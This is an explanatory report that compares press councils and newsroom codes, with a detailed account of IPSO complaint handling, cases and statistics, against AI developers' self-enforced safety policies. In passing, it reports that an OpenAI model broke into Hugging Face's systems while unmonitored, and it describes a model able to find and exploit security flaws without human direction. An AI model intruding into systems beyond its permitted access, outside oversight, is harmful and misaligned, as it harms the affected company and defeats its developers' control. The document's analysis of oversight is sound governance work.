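# Press councils and newsroom codes as a model for enforcing AI developers' own safety policies

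## What do newsroom codes and AI safety policies have in common?

A newsroom code is a written set of standards that a news organisation adopts for its own journalists or a whole industry adopts together. In many countries the industry also founds and pays for a press council (or media council), which decides whether a publication has broken the code. Sweden has had one since 1916. The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish rules for themselves, in safety policies that set out how they will assess and limit their models' dangers. Readers who think a newspaper has broken its code can often complain to a press council, but there is no comparable body for people who think an AI developer has broken its safety policy. Whether the press council model could fill that gap depends first on how similar newsroom codes and AI safety policies are.

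### What a newsroom code contains

Newsroom codes differ more in length and wording than in substance. *Self-regulation and self-regulatory press and media councils*, a short statement by the Alliance of Independent Press Councils of Europe (AIPCE), groups their contents under four themes: truthfulness, independence, fair play, and respect for privacy and human dignity.

The British Editors' Code of Practice illustrates how such themes become rules. Editors must take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading material, and must correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. They must also give people a fair chance to reply to significant inaccuracies, and respect private and family life. Several of the code's rules, including the one on privacy, allow exceptions if an editor can show that publication served the public interest. A committee made up mostly of editors writes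 the code. In the United States, which has no national press council, large newspapers write their own codes, and the Society of Professional Journalists publishes one that nobody enforces.

With only a code, editors judge their own conduct. A press council gives that job to a panel, which may include journalists, media organisations and members of the public, depending on the country. The panel rules on complaints from outside, publishes its rulings and asks the publication to print them too. The Alliance of Independent Press Councils of Europe (AIPCE) calls the rulings moral statements and says councils do not impose fines. That is nearly right, but the rules of Britain's largest council, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), allow it to fine. AIPCE also says the rulings have a major impact, but it is speaking for its own members and gives no figures.

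### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the state

IPSO is an example of self-regulation, in which the industry writes and enforces its own rules. Publishers fund it, and no law requires them to join. Co-regulation is self-regulation that a statute recognises, requires or rewards. In Ireland, for example, the Defamation Act 2009 sets the conditions a press council must meet for formal recognition, and the Press Council of Ireland has met them. Under state regulation, a public authority enforces legally binding rules. Ofcom, the statutory regulator of British broadcasting, writes the Broadcasting Code and can fine a broadcaster or withdraw its licence. The same story can therefore fall under IPSO when a newspaper prints it and under Ofcom when a television channel airs it.

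Press councils choose self-regulation on principle, because government regulation of journalism would, in AIPCE's view, go against the freedom of the press.

### What a safety policy contains

AI safety policies are much younger than newsroom codes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with one, though that figure predates February 2026.

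In most of the policies, the developer names the kinds of severe harm it worries about and sets capability thresholds for each. These are levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further protection. The developer then tests its models against the thresholds and promises safeguards for any model that reaches one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the simplest example of the pattern. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in September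 2026, to its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools and access, find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also committed to publishing its findings with each frontier model release. Developers usually do this in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The framework is due for replacement. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems now being built. The April 2025 version still seems to be current as of early December 2026.

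Google's procedure has more steps. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page with the version history, had nothing newer in July. It covers four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine-learning research by AI, together with misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend)

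Google defines Critical Capability Levels for each domain and, for some domains, a lower "tracked" level where the risk is significant but not yet severe. Staff test a new model before its first external release, though they may skip this for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. The tests have an alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually combines security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with measures such as monitoring how people use it. If a model reaches a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

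Google has no fixed test for what is "acceptable", but it lists factors to consider. These include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, and what rival models can already do. The last factor matters because a dangerous ability is thought to add little risk if others already offer it with few protections. Google may apply the recommended level of security or decide on other grounds that the existing level is adequate. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". British editors have a loosely similar excuse in privacy cases when the material was already public, but the press council decides how much that counts, whereas Google makes its own decision.

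Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit of the three about which promises are firm. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on a policy page last updated on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to devise new types. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage. The fourth concerns the automation of research in key fields, beginning with AI research.

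For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its present protections, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and rewards for people who find ways round them. The industry-wide recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic declines to commit to them unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

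The firm promises that remain are largely about procedure. One is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," which anyone can check against the publication dates. The reports must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic may redact passages in the public version, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

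Anthropic mostly enforces the policy itself. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and receives employees' reports of possible breaches, although employees can also report to someone else. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to notify its board, and it "may provide public notice". About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were good. These arrangements give outsiders no way to complain.

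AI safety policies are not entirely self-regulation. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some developers now keep a second document for the legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone alleging a breach would therefore have to establish which document the company had violated, since one is tied to a statute and the other may not be.

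### Usage rules and model behaviour

Developers publish other rules that are easy to confuse with a safety policy, such as usage policies, which bind customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for example, gathered the company's scattered rules on fake accounts and influence campaigns into one section, in force since 12 November. Developers enforce these rules against users who break them.

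Developers also write documents describing how a model should behave, including what it should refuse, how honest it should be and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A model can depart from such a description without anyone at the company having broken a promise, because training shapes behaviour imperfectly. Only the safety policy is about the developer's own conduct, as a newsroom code is about the publisher's.

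### Editorial liability and duty of care

Editorial liability is an editor's or publisher's legal responsibility for what appears in print, chiefly under defamation and privacy law. If an article falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can sue the newspaper, regardless of what its code allows or its press council decides.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers owe one to other road users, and anyone harmed by a driver's breach of it can sue for compensation. Press codes developed alongside editorial liability, so the comparison depends partly on whether AI developers face similar liability.

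### The comparison so far

In *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* (2023), Berengueres, a computer scientist, and Sandell, a journalist, made an early case that the makers of systems that generate content could learn from journalism. They argued that the computing profession's ethics codes are inadequate for such systems, and objected in particular to the blanket disclaimers that accompany chatbots. One user had compared such a disclaimer to the New York Times announcing on its front page that its content may be wrong and that it is not responsible.

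Sandell took the argument further in *What AI Owners Can Learn From Journalism* (Technology and Society, 2025). She argued that newspapers adopted standards because sensational reporting threatened their credibility, and that concern for reputation did more than the law to keep them honest. She recommended that AI companies write codes of conduct and appoint ombudsmen to receive reports of false or harmful output. She also said there was little or no commentary on how AI companies might emulate the press.

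Both pieces concern what a model writes, so they are more relevant to documents on model behaviour than to safety policies. An ombudsman, unlike a press council, works for the organisation that people are complaining about. Neither piece develops a comparison with press councils, and if a full comparison exists elsewhere, it is not well known.

The news and AI industries both write their own rules. But a press council normally applies one code to many publications, while each AI developer has written its own policy with its own thresholds and vocabulary, so a council for AI would start with a dozen codes.

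The leading AI developers now publicly support regulation, which does not fit a second supposed likeness, that both industries resist state control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* encourages governments "to act urgently" and asks them to impose security requirements on developers, including OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that supports legislation in general may still oppose a particular bill, but no developer shares the press's objection in principle, which is that a state regulator is itself the danger. Anthropic's policy also leaves room for something like a press council. It favours third-party oversight of all frontier developers and suggests that, until this exists, independent bodies might enforce high standards "via voluntary mechanisms".

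The two industries differ most in what outsiders can see. A newspaper's possible breaches are usually in print, where anyone can check them against the code. But a code also covers how reporters get their stories, and journalists at the News of the World hacked people's phones for years before the scale of it came out in 2011. AI developers' breaches are more often hidden. Outsiders can notice a late Risk Report or a missing system card, but they cannot see which tests the staff ran, how well the company guards its weights or what it does with models that it never releases. Anthropic's own review found that it had once finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which the company recorded in its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The public knows that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke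 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI admitted it, as Constantin reported.

A complaints system also needs people to bring complaints. Someone whom a newspaper has misquoted or photographed through a bedroom window generally finds out and has every reason to object. But a weak safeguard against biological weapons may injure nobody for years, and the people it puts at risk have no way of knowing that they have grounds to complain.

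## How does a press council handle a complaint?

Most press council cases begin with a complaint from outside, so the rules on who may complain largely determine what a council examines. IPSO will consider a complaint from anyone who thinks a publication has got a significant fact wrong. For the rest of the Editors' Code, including privacy, harassment and discrimination, it normally wants to hear from the person directly affected or someone acting with their permission. IPSO's *Our complaints process* explains that strangers do not know how the subject of a story feels about it, and that the subject should be free to decide whether to complain.

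A third-party complaint comes from someone the conduct did not personally affect. If the complaint is not about accuracy, IPSO can accept it only if it comes from a group representing the people affected, the alleged breach is significant, and there is a substantial public interest in hearing it. The group does not need the consent of the person in the article.

Other councils have different rules on who can complain. In a survey published in presscouncils.eu's *Preparing to make a complaint*, councils were split almost evenly on whether complainants must be personally affected. In Sweden, complainants must have suffered harm from the coverage, and readers must be able to identify them. In Finland, people who weren't affected can complain about most things, but not about an invasion of someone else's privacy or the mistreatment of someone else in an interview. In Catalonia, anyone can complain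 under any point in the code.

Complainants also have to meet a deadline. IPSO allows four months from publication, or up to a year if the article is still online and a fair investigation is possible. The limit is three months in Sweden and Finland, and a year in Germany. Legal action can also prevent a council from taking a complaint. IPSO does not ordinarily take a case while the two sides are exchanging lawyers' letters, and the Dutch council makes complainants agree not to take the same case to court, according to *Get on TRACK* (Koene, 2025). Koene is the Dutch council's secretary, and her study of media councils draws on 144 experts and stakeholders in 18 European countries.

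### From the first sift to the ruling

IPSO's staff first check that a complaint is within the council's remit and points to a possible breach. IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) exclude broadcasting, advertising, books and matters of taste from the remit, and allow staff to reject complaints that merely argue a point of opinion. According to Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, more than half of the complaints made in 2025 went no further than this check. Sparkes and Chivers, who are critics of IPSO, object that it does not publish its reasons for these rejections.

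Many people whose complaints fail at this stage do not get an explanation. IPSO always replies to people who complain about coverage of themselves, but if other complainants have heard nothing after 21 days, it has closed their complaint. The trade magazine InPublishing reported that IPSO cut back on individual replies so that staff could spend longer on complaints that raise a possible breach. The publishers that IPSO regulates approved the change. Complainants who disagree with a rejection have 35 days to ask for a review by the Complaints Committee, which also makes IPSO's rulings.

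If a complaint passes the initial screening, IPSO normally sends it to the publication and gives the two sides up to 28 days to settle it themselves. An editor can offer remedies that IPSO cannot order, such as a private apology, the deletion of a picture or a promise about future coverage. An editor can also offer nothing and defend the story.

If the two sides do not settle, a complaints officer investigates by sending written questions to the publication, and sometimes to the complainant. Each normally has seven days to answer. The officer keeps trying to mediate, and if that works, IPSO publishes a summary of the settlement without ruling on whether there was a breach. IPSO can also close a case when the publication has offered a remedy it considers satisfactory, even if the complainant has rejected it.

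The remaining cases go to the Complaints Committee, which decides them using only written material that both sides have seen. If it finds a breach, it can require the publication to print a correction or an adjudication, which is IPSO's account of what the publication did wrong. Either side then has 14 days to request a review by the Independent Complaints Reviewer. The reviewer considers only whether the process was seriously flawed, and can send a case back to the committee but cannot overturn the ruling.

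### A worked example: "one in 12"

On 23 January 2025, the Daily Telegraph ran the front-page headline "One in 12 in London is illegal migrant". The story was based on a study of hidden water users that Thames Water had commissioned. The economist Jonathan Portes complained to IPSO the same day. Others also complained, and IPSO chose Portes as lead complainant and investigated his complaint on behalf of them all. The full ruling is in IPSO's *Minutes of the Complaints Committee Meeting* (2025).

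The outcome of the case depended on Clause 1 of the Editors' Code, which covers accuracy. It requires publications to take care over accuracy, including by avoiding headlines that the text does not support (Clause 1(i)), and to correct significant errors (Clause 1(ii)).

The study put the number of illegal migrants in London at between 390,355 and 585,533, and the population at 7,044,667. The Telegraph divided the population by the highest estimate:

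7,044,667 ÷ 585,533 ≈ 12

But the population figure left out the illegal migrants themselves. Adding them to the total first gives a different answer:

(7,044,667 + 585,533) ÷ 585,533 ≈ 13

The same method gives about one in 19 with the lowest estimate. The 7 million figure was also for Thames Water's London supply zone, which excludes places such as Harrow and includes Watford and St Albans. London itself has about 9 million people.

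Portes mainly argued that the newspaper had used the wrong population, that it had presented the top of a range as if it were the answer, and that the estimates included people he did not regard as illegal migrants. These were people with indefinite leave to remain (permission to settle in the UK) and children born in Britain to parents without legal status. He cited definitions from the Home Office and the United Nations.

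The Telegraph gave IPSO the Thames Water study, a map of the supply zone and research papers that counted such children as unauthorised migrants. It admitted that "one in 12" was wrong, but called this a human error of "statistical detail" that did not affect the story's main point. It also argued that it was up to the researchers to decide whom to count.

By then the newspaper had already tried to settle. On 29 January, the day IPSO told it of a possible breach, it offered a correction that dealt only with the population figure. Portes rejected this. Two days later it offered a fuller version, saying that the figure should have been "up to one in 13". Portes found this broadly acceptable, but he wanted it to admit more clearly that the headline was wrong and to appear on the front page. The Telegraph published the correction without his agreement, online on 31 January and on page 2 of the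 newspaper the next day, and IPSO opened its investigation.

The committee met in May and found a breach of Clause 1(i). The Telegraph had done the sum itself and got it wrong, had treated the supply zone as London, and had left the words "up to" out of the headline. The committee found no breach over whom the study had counted. It thought "illegal immigrant" was the wrong term for people with indefinite leave to remain, but held that the newspaper was responsible only for reporting the study accurately.

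The committee also decided that the error was significant enough to need correcting, and that the Telegraph had already corrected it. The correction had appeared within three days of IPSO's warning. IPSO generally wants a correction on the same page as the error or further forward, which here would have meant the front page. But the committee said that front-page corrections were generally for the most serious breaches, and that readers would expect to find a correction in the regular column on page 2. It therefore upheld the complaint in part and ordered nothing further. Portes asked for a review of the process, but the reviewer rejected the request, and the case closed on 6 June, 19 weeks after the complaint.

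The result was lenient in at least one respect. The committee had criticised the newspaper for confusing London with the supply zone, but the new online headline, "Up to one in 13 in London is an illegal migrant", still referred to London.

### When IPSO orders a remedy

A later case against the Telegraph's website ended differently. In May 2025, the website ran an article about a couple who earned £345,000 and could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Ian Fraser complained that the family did not seem to exist and that their photographs were stock images. The website had removed the article within seven hours. It apologised more than three weeks later, admitting that the pictures did not show the family and that it could not verify the details.

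IPSO asked how the article came to be published, but the Telegraph declined to explain, saying its internal investigation was confidential. According to IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the committee still ruled against the newspaper because it expects publications to show what they did to avoid errors, and the Telegraph had produced no evidence of adequate checks. The committee decided a correction could not put things right because the newspaper could not say which parts of the story were true.

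Instead, it ordered the Telegraph to publish the adjudication as a separate article, linked from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours and from the earlier apology. The case took more than eight months.

### What the committee decides, and what it leaves open

In one case the committee said it could not determine how many illegal migrants live in London, and in the other it never found out whether the family existed. Under Clause 1(i), it mainly asks whether the publication took care, which it can often answer from the publication's notes and records.

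Another complaint at the same May meeting shows the limits of this approach. Faye Hogan complained about a report in the Telegraph & Argus, a Bradford newspaper, on the inquest into her partner's death in a road crash. She said evidence given at the inquest, that her partner had threatened a driver with a machete, was untrue. The newspaper produced the reporter's notes of the hearing, and the committee rejected the complaint. A newspaper has to report accurately what was said at an inquest, but is not responsible for whether that evidence was true.

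Publications cannot always shift responsibility to a source in this way. The Daily Mail repeated the "one in 12" figure and, in IPSO's *Booth v Daily Mail* (2025), cited the Telegraph's article in its defence. According to Tobitt's *Telegraph inaccurately calculated ‘one in 12 in London is illegal migrant’ stat*, the Mail said it was reasonable to assume that the central premise was accurate. IPSO upheld the complaint. It also partly upheld a complaint about a Telegraph comment piece that had repeated the figure, noting that the newspaper did not seem to have rechecked it.

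### Who sits on the panel

IPSO's Complaints Committee has 12 seats: the chair, six independent members and five people with experience in the industry. Serving editors, members of the House of Commons and ministers cannot sit on it. IPSO's board appoints the committee but must take account of the views of the Regulatory Funding Company, through which the publishers fund IPSO.

Impress, a smaller British council, excludes working journalists as well as editors. In Germany, publishers appoint half of the council and journalists' unions appoint the other half, with no seats for the public, according to presscouncils.eu's *Preparation prior to complaint-handling body*. Koene reports that critics have compared councils without outside members to "the butcher inspecting his own meat". Finland's panel has a chair, eight media members and five members of the public.

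In Sweden, complaints go first to the Media Ombudsman, who serves the whole industry, unlike a newspaper's in-house ombudsman. Medieombudsmannen's *Årsberättelse 2022* (2023) describes the office as part of the media's self-regulation, neither a court nor a public authority. But the people who formally appoint the ombudsman are mostly from outside the industry: the chair of the bar association, the parliamentary ombudsman and the chair of the National Press Club. The ombudsman can dismiss a complaint or pass it to the Media Ethics Council, and people whose complaints are dismissed can take them to the council themselves. The council has 12 members, including a judge who leads it, six people from the media and five from the public.

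A press council can work without a common code. Canada's National NewsMedia Council has none and holds its members to the ethical guidelines each has written, according to the presscouncils.eu survey. Differences between AI developers' policies would therefore not rule out a single council for all of them.

### Inquiries without a complaint

Sometimes nobody complains because the people affected do not know what has happened, as with the victims of phone hacking. IPSO's board can ask the committee to look into a serious breach without a complaint, but not if the alleged breach concerns accuracy. For most of the code, the board must be unanimous and, where appropriate, have the consent of the people most closely involved. If those people could complain themselves, the board also needs compelling reasons to think they will not.

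Many press councils can start a case without receiving a complaint. In the presscouncils.eu survey, 26 of the 38 councils said they could do this. Several added that they rarely or never did, and one had not done so in 20 years. Impress can also investigate without a complaint.

IPSO can also open a standards investigation, a stronger kind of inquiry meant mainly for serious and systemic breaches. A panel of three, two of them independent, can ask for documents and interview editors and journalists. If a publisher refuses to hand over documents, IPSO can go to court to enforce the membership contract, although it cannot demand legally privileged material or anything that would reveal a confidential source. IPSO has no power to compel documents when handling an ordinary complaint, which is why the Telegraph could decline to explain the school-fees story.

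The Press Recognition Panel, set up under a royal charter to vet press regulators, thinks IPSO relies too heavily on individual complaints. Its *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) calls IPSO's approach "a narrow complaints-handling model" and concludes that it does not protect the public effectively. The panel has recognised Impress, but IPSO has never sought recognition.

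### Sanctions, from mildest to strongest

No council has all of the following sanctions, and most have only the first few.

1. The council publishes a finding that the publication broke the code. Germany has two grades at this level, an advisory notice and a disapproval.
2. The publication has to print a correction. IPSO can set its wording, size and position.
3. The publication has to print the council's criticism. IPSO's adjudications work this way, as does the public reprimand, the most serious of Germany's three grades.
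4. The council supervises the publisher more closely. IPSO can require quarterly reports on how a publication handles complaints, but these stay confidential.
5. The publication pays a fixed fee. In Sweden, this was 13,000 kronor for small publications and 32,000 for larger ones at the time of the survey in presscouncils.eu's *Consequences of Complaints Procedures*.
6. The publisher pays a fine. Impress can charge up to 1% of annual turnover, with a ceiling of £1 million. IPSO can impose fines and costs, but only after a standards investigation and only if the conduct is sufficiently serious.
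7. The publisher loses its membership. IPSO can end a publisher's contract, and the journalists' associations in Croatia and Slovenia can exclude individual journalists.

Of the 38 councils in the survey, 29 expected publications to print the decision or a summary of it, and only three reported any financial consequences. Denmark is unusual in backing the duty to publish with criminal penalties, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024).

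### Why the place of publication matters

Most councils have no legal power over the press, so they depend on sanctions that publishers will accept. Publishers are more likely to agree to print a ruling than to pay a large fine. Koene also records the argument of principle that the threat of financial penalties could lead journalists to censor themselves. She reports that people often call the councils "toothless tigers" because their sanctions are weak.

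Printing a ruling is still a penalty of sorts, as Fidalgo points out in *Press Councils in Portugal and France*, because the publication has to publish a judgment against itself. IPSO's *Complaints FAQs* describe a critical adjudication as "a very strong deterrent". That is IPSO's view of its own sanction, but editors do have reasons to dislike it, since they must give up space to tell their readers, in someone else's words, that they got something wrong.

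The effect of a ruling depends on where the newspaper prints it. Many people who saw "one in 12" on the front page will not have turned to the corrections column on page 2, and some will have seen only the headline in a shop. A correction that few of them read does little to undo the error or punish the editor.

Some councils set detailed rules for publishing their decisions. In Flanders, a news website must keep the decision on its homepage for at least 24 hours, link it to the original article and leave it online for at least a year. The council in French-speaking Belgium requires 48 hours on the homepage. Danish publications must give the ruling a place similar to that of the original article, and Finnish ones must publish it without further comment. In Germany, a website must link from the original article to the announcement of the reprimand.

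Only 15 of the 38 councils said they specify how prominently a publication must run their decision, and 21 set a deadline. Publications do not always comply. Fifteen councils said their decisions always appeared after an upheld complaint, nine said "often", and three said "never".

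## What do press councils achieve?

A press council could give complainants redress, get errors corrected, change how journalists work, and give readers more reason to trust the press. Councils publish plenty of complaint statistics, but these mostly concern redress. There is much less evidence about journalists' conduct or readers' trust, and a good deal of it comes from the councils themselves.

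### One year of complaints to IPSO

IPSO received 6,534 complaints and enquiries in 2025. It investigated 555 of them, according to Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, with these results:

- IPSO upheld 53, in whole or in part.
- It investigated 62 and found no breach.
- The publication and the complainant settled 193.
- IPSO set aside 191 because somebody else was the lead complainant.
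- The complainant dropped 56.

Journalism.co.uk's *IPSO Annual Report*, a news item on the same figures, lists another 5,729 as outside IPSO's remit. A further 140 were still open, and IPSO dealt with 110 in other ways, such as giving advice.

IPSO reported that 68% of investigations had a "favourable outcome for complainants". The Press Recognition Panel replied that fewer than 1% of complaints led to a finding of a breach, and that upheld complaints and settlements together came to less than 4%. Both calculations are correct and use the same data, but IPSO divided by the number of investigations and the Panel by the number of complaints.

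| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable outcomes (IPSO) | (53 + 193) ÷ (555 − 191) | 68% |
| Upheld, as a share of rulings | 53 ÷ (53 + 62) | 46% |
| Upheld, as a share of investigations | 53 ÷ 555 | 9.5% |
| Upheld or settled, as a share of all complaints (Press Recognition Panel) | (53 + 193) ÷ 6,284 | 3.9% |
| Upheld, as a share of all complaints (Press Recognition Panel) | 53 ÷ 6,284 | 0.8% |

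The panel's total of 6,284 consists of the 555 investigations and the 5,729 complaints that IPSO did not investigate.

IPSO's 68% excludes the thousands of people whose complaints it rejected at its first check. IPSO has not always made this clear. Its *Annual Report 2024* gives a similar figure, 71% over three years, for complaints "within our remit", but a table in the same report also counts rejected complaints as in remit. On that definition, The Sun had 1,123 complaints in remit in 2024, and IPSO rejected 1,113 of them.

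A favourable outcome may not please the complainant. Press Gazette wrote that complainants were "satisfied" in 68% of cases, but it based that figure on the outcomes of complaints rather than on what complainants thought of them. Jonathan Portes's complaint about the "one in 12" headline counts as a success because IPSO upheld part of it, although he later asked for a review.

Settlements are even harder to judge. Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, argues in a post on the media law blog Inforrm that complainants often accept a token remedy because the process has exhausted them, but it gives no figures. IPSO counts a full apology and a grudging offer each as one settlement, so its totals don't show how often this happens.

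IPSO is also inconsistent about the 191 complaints it set aside. It counts them among its 555 investigations, a total that allowed it to report a large increase on 2024, but leaves them out of the total behind the 68%. Including them would lower that figure to 44%. There is a good reason to leave them out, since one investigation can cover everyone who complained about the same article. But then IPSO carried out 364 investigations, not 555. The Press Recognition Panel points out that this is the same number as in 2023. It is still 57 more than in 2024.

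### Why the panel's percentages mislead too

The Press Recognition Panel's total counts each person who complains, even when many complain about the same article. In 2025, The Spectator attracted 469 complaints about seven articles. In 2022, a single column in The Sun about the Duchess of Sussex drew 25,100 of the year's 38,658 complaints. IPSO eventually ruled against the newspaper on a complaint from two representative groups, yet the panel's method would have made this case count heavily against IPSO's record.

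French-speaking Belgium's council instead counts complaints by the number of articles and programmes concerned. It reported a record 243 in 2025, from 1,022 people, according to The Brussels Times' *More than 1,000 people filed complaints against French-speaking Belgian media in 2025* (2026).

AI could make counts of complainants even less useful. IPSO has received 25,000 complaints over articles about the head of the Southbank Centre, a London arts centre, nearly four times its total for 2025. Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints* reported that IPSO had referred the matter to the data protection regulator. Slovenia's council has a milder version of the problem. Novinarsko častno razsodišče's *Poročilo o delu Novinarskega častnega razsodišča v letu 2025* says that people now use AI to help them write complaints, but the results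 are poorly argued and the council has to ask for more detail, which slows its work.

The panel's total also includes complaints that IPSO had no power to uphold. Of the 6,217 IPSO did not investigate in 2024, 185 were about publications it does not regulate and 140 arrived too late. Complainants dropped another 804.

But the largest group by far, 3,840 complaints, failed because IPSO saw no possible breach of the code. Hacked Off puts the number dismissed at the first stage in 2025 at 3,785. How well IPSO protects the public depends heavily on whether those decisions were right, which can't be determined from the percentages. Hacked Off says it has seen strong complaints rejected without investigation, but doesn't say how many. An outsider could check the decisions by rereading a random sample of the rejected complaints.

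IPSO's rules on who may complain account for some of the others. In 2024, more than 1,000 people complained about the Sun headline "Family's tributes to sword lad, 14". IPSO did not investigate, because none of them was complaining for the family or with its permission. The rule may have spared the family an inquiry it did not want, but it also meant IPSO never decided whether the headline broke the code.

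Complainants also care about speed. In 2025, IPSO took an average of 81 days to handle complaints that raised a possible breach, and 12 days for the rest. Hacked Off says a case takes five or six months to reach a ruling, which is compatible with the 81-day average because that average includes cases that settled early.

### Fines and standards investigations

IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, which it must do before it can fine one. The Press Recognition Panel concludes that IPSO does not effectively deter serious or repeated misconduct. Hacked Off thinks the threshold for an investigation is too high, because a breach must be both serious and systemic, but says some publishers have clearly met it.

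IPSO seems to regard formal investigation as unnecessary when a publisher cooperates, judging by its handling of the Jewish Chronicle. In 2024, the newspaper's website published a freelance journalist's series of articles about the war in Gaza, and concerns later arose about them. IPSO looked into the matter and was satisfied that the newspaper had acted decisively by removing the articles and apologising. It worked closely with the newspaper during the first half of 2025, and its board published a statement in April, but it did not open a standards investigation.

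That approach may get problems fixed quickly, but it is less convincing when the same publications keep breaking the code. The Telegraph titles had 12 breaches in 2025, the most of any British news brand, although IPSO upheld only one of the complaints in full. The Express had six, three of them upheld in full. Press Gazette had earlier counted 12 for the Express because it used the date of the ruling, whereas IPSO uses the date it logged the complaint.

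A dozen breaches is few for a newspaper that publishes many thousands of articles a year, but the type of breach is more worrying. Press Gazette has also reported that IPSO repeatedly censured the Express over misleading headlines. If critical rulings deterred newspapers as strongly as IPSO believes, the Express should have stopped making the same mistake.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since IPSO is defending its own record and the panel runs the recognition system that IPSO has declined to join. The Jeffrey Review, an external review of IPSO published in 2023, was more favourable than the panel. According to IPSO's summary, the review found that IPSO was "well-led and managed" and had "influenced the industry for the better". IPSO says the review also left its board with questions, including whether to introduce new sanctions for upheld complaints.

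### How other councils compare

The German council received 2,215 complaints in 2024, up from 1,850 in 2023, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2024*. It issued a then-record 86 reprimands, its most serious sanction, up from the previous high of 73 in 2023. Of these, 38 were for a serious lack of journalistic care, such as poor research or a headline that the facts did not support, according to Deutscher Presserat's *2024* (2025).

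Complaints rose along with reprimands, and in both years the number of reprimands was 3.9% of the number of complaints, so the rise in reprimands does not necessarily mean that journalism got worse or the council got stricter. The council set another record for reprimands in 2025, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Einladung zur Vorstellung unseres Jahresberichts* (2026). Readers were especially critical of coverage of the Middle East that year.

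In Switzerland, complaints to the press council more than doubled in three years, from 85 in 2022 to 178 in 2025. Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) lists 20 complaints upheld in whole or in part and 25 rejected. The upheld share of those 45 complaints is 44%, close to IPSO's 46% when only its rulings are counted.

Other councils find breaches far more often. Slovenia's found them in 61% of complaints in 2025. Serbia's received 185 complaints that year, more than twice as many as in 2024, and found a breach in 110 (59%) and no breach in 23, according to its *(2025) PRESS COUNCIL ANNUAL REPORT*. Most of the rest failed on formal grounds, ended in mediation or were withdrawn.

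The share of complaints that succeed is about 70 times as high in Serbia as in Britain, but most of the gap could come from who complains and about what. A council that receives thousands of complaints from annoyed readers will uphold a smaller share than one that receives fewer, better-prepared complaints. In Serbia, 21 of the complaints came from nongovernmental organisations and 12 from members of the complaints commission. Newspapers may also behave worse in some countries than in others.

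Serbia's council avoids part of this problem by checking newspapers without waiting for a complaint. Between July and December 2025, it found 7,346 violations of the journalists' code in 4,506 articles in nine national newspapers, according to the Serbian Press Council's *Results of the Work of the Complaints Commission* (2026). In those six months, its monitoring found about 40 offending articles for every complaint on which it found a breach in all of 2025. Complaints therefore cover only a small part of what newspapers do wrong, at least in Serbia, and a change in their number is weak evidence that journalism is getting better or worse.

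### Do publications correct their mistakes?

Accuracy is the most common subject of complaints to IPSO. In 2025, 78% of complaints mentioned accuracy, 35% discrimination and 19% privacy. Most complainants might therefore expect a correction.

It is hard to say how many complainants get a published correction. IPSO's outcome chart for 2024 shows that publications resolved 134 complaints directly with the complainant and that IPSO resolved another 31 through mediation. But these totals include every kind of settlement, from a published correction to a private letter.

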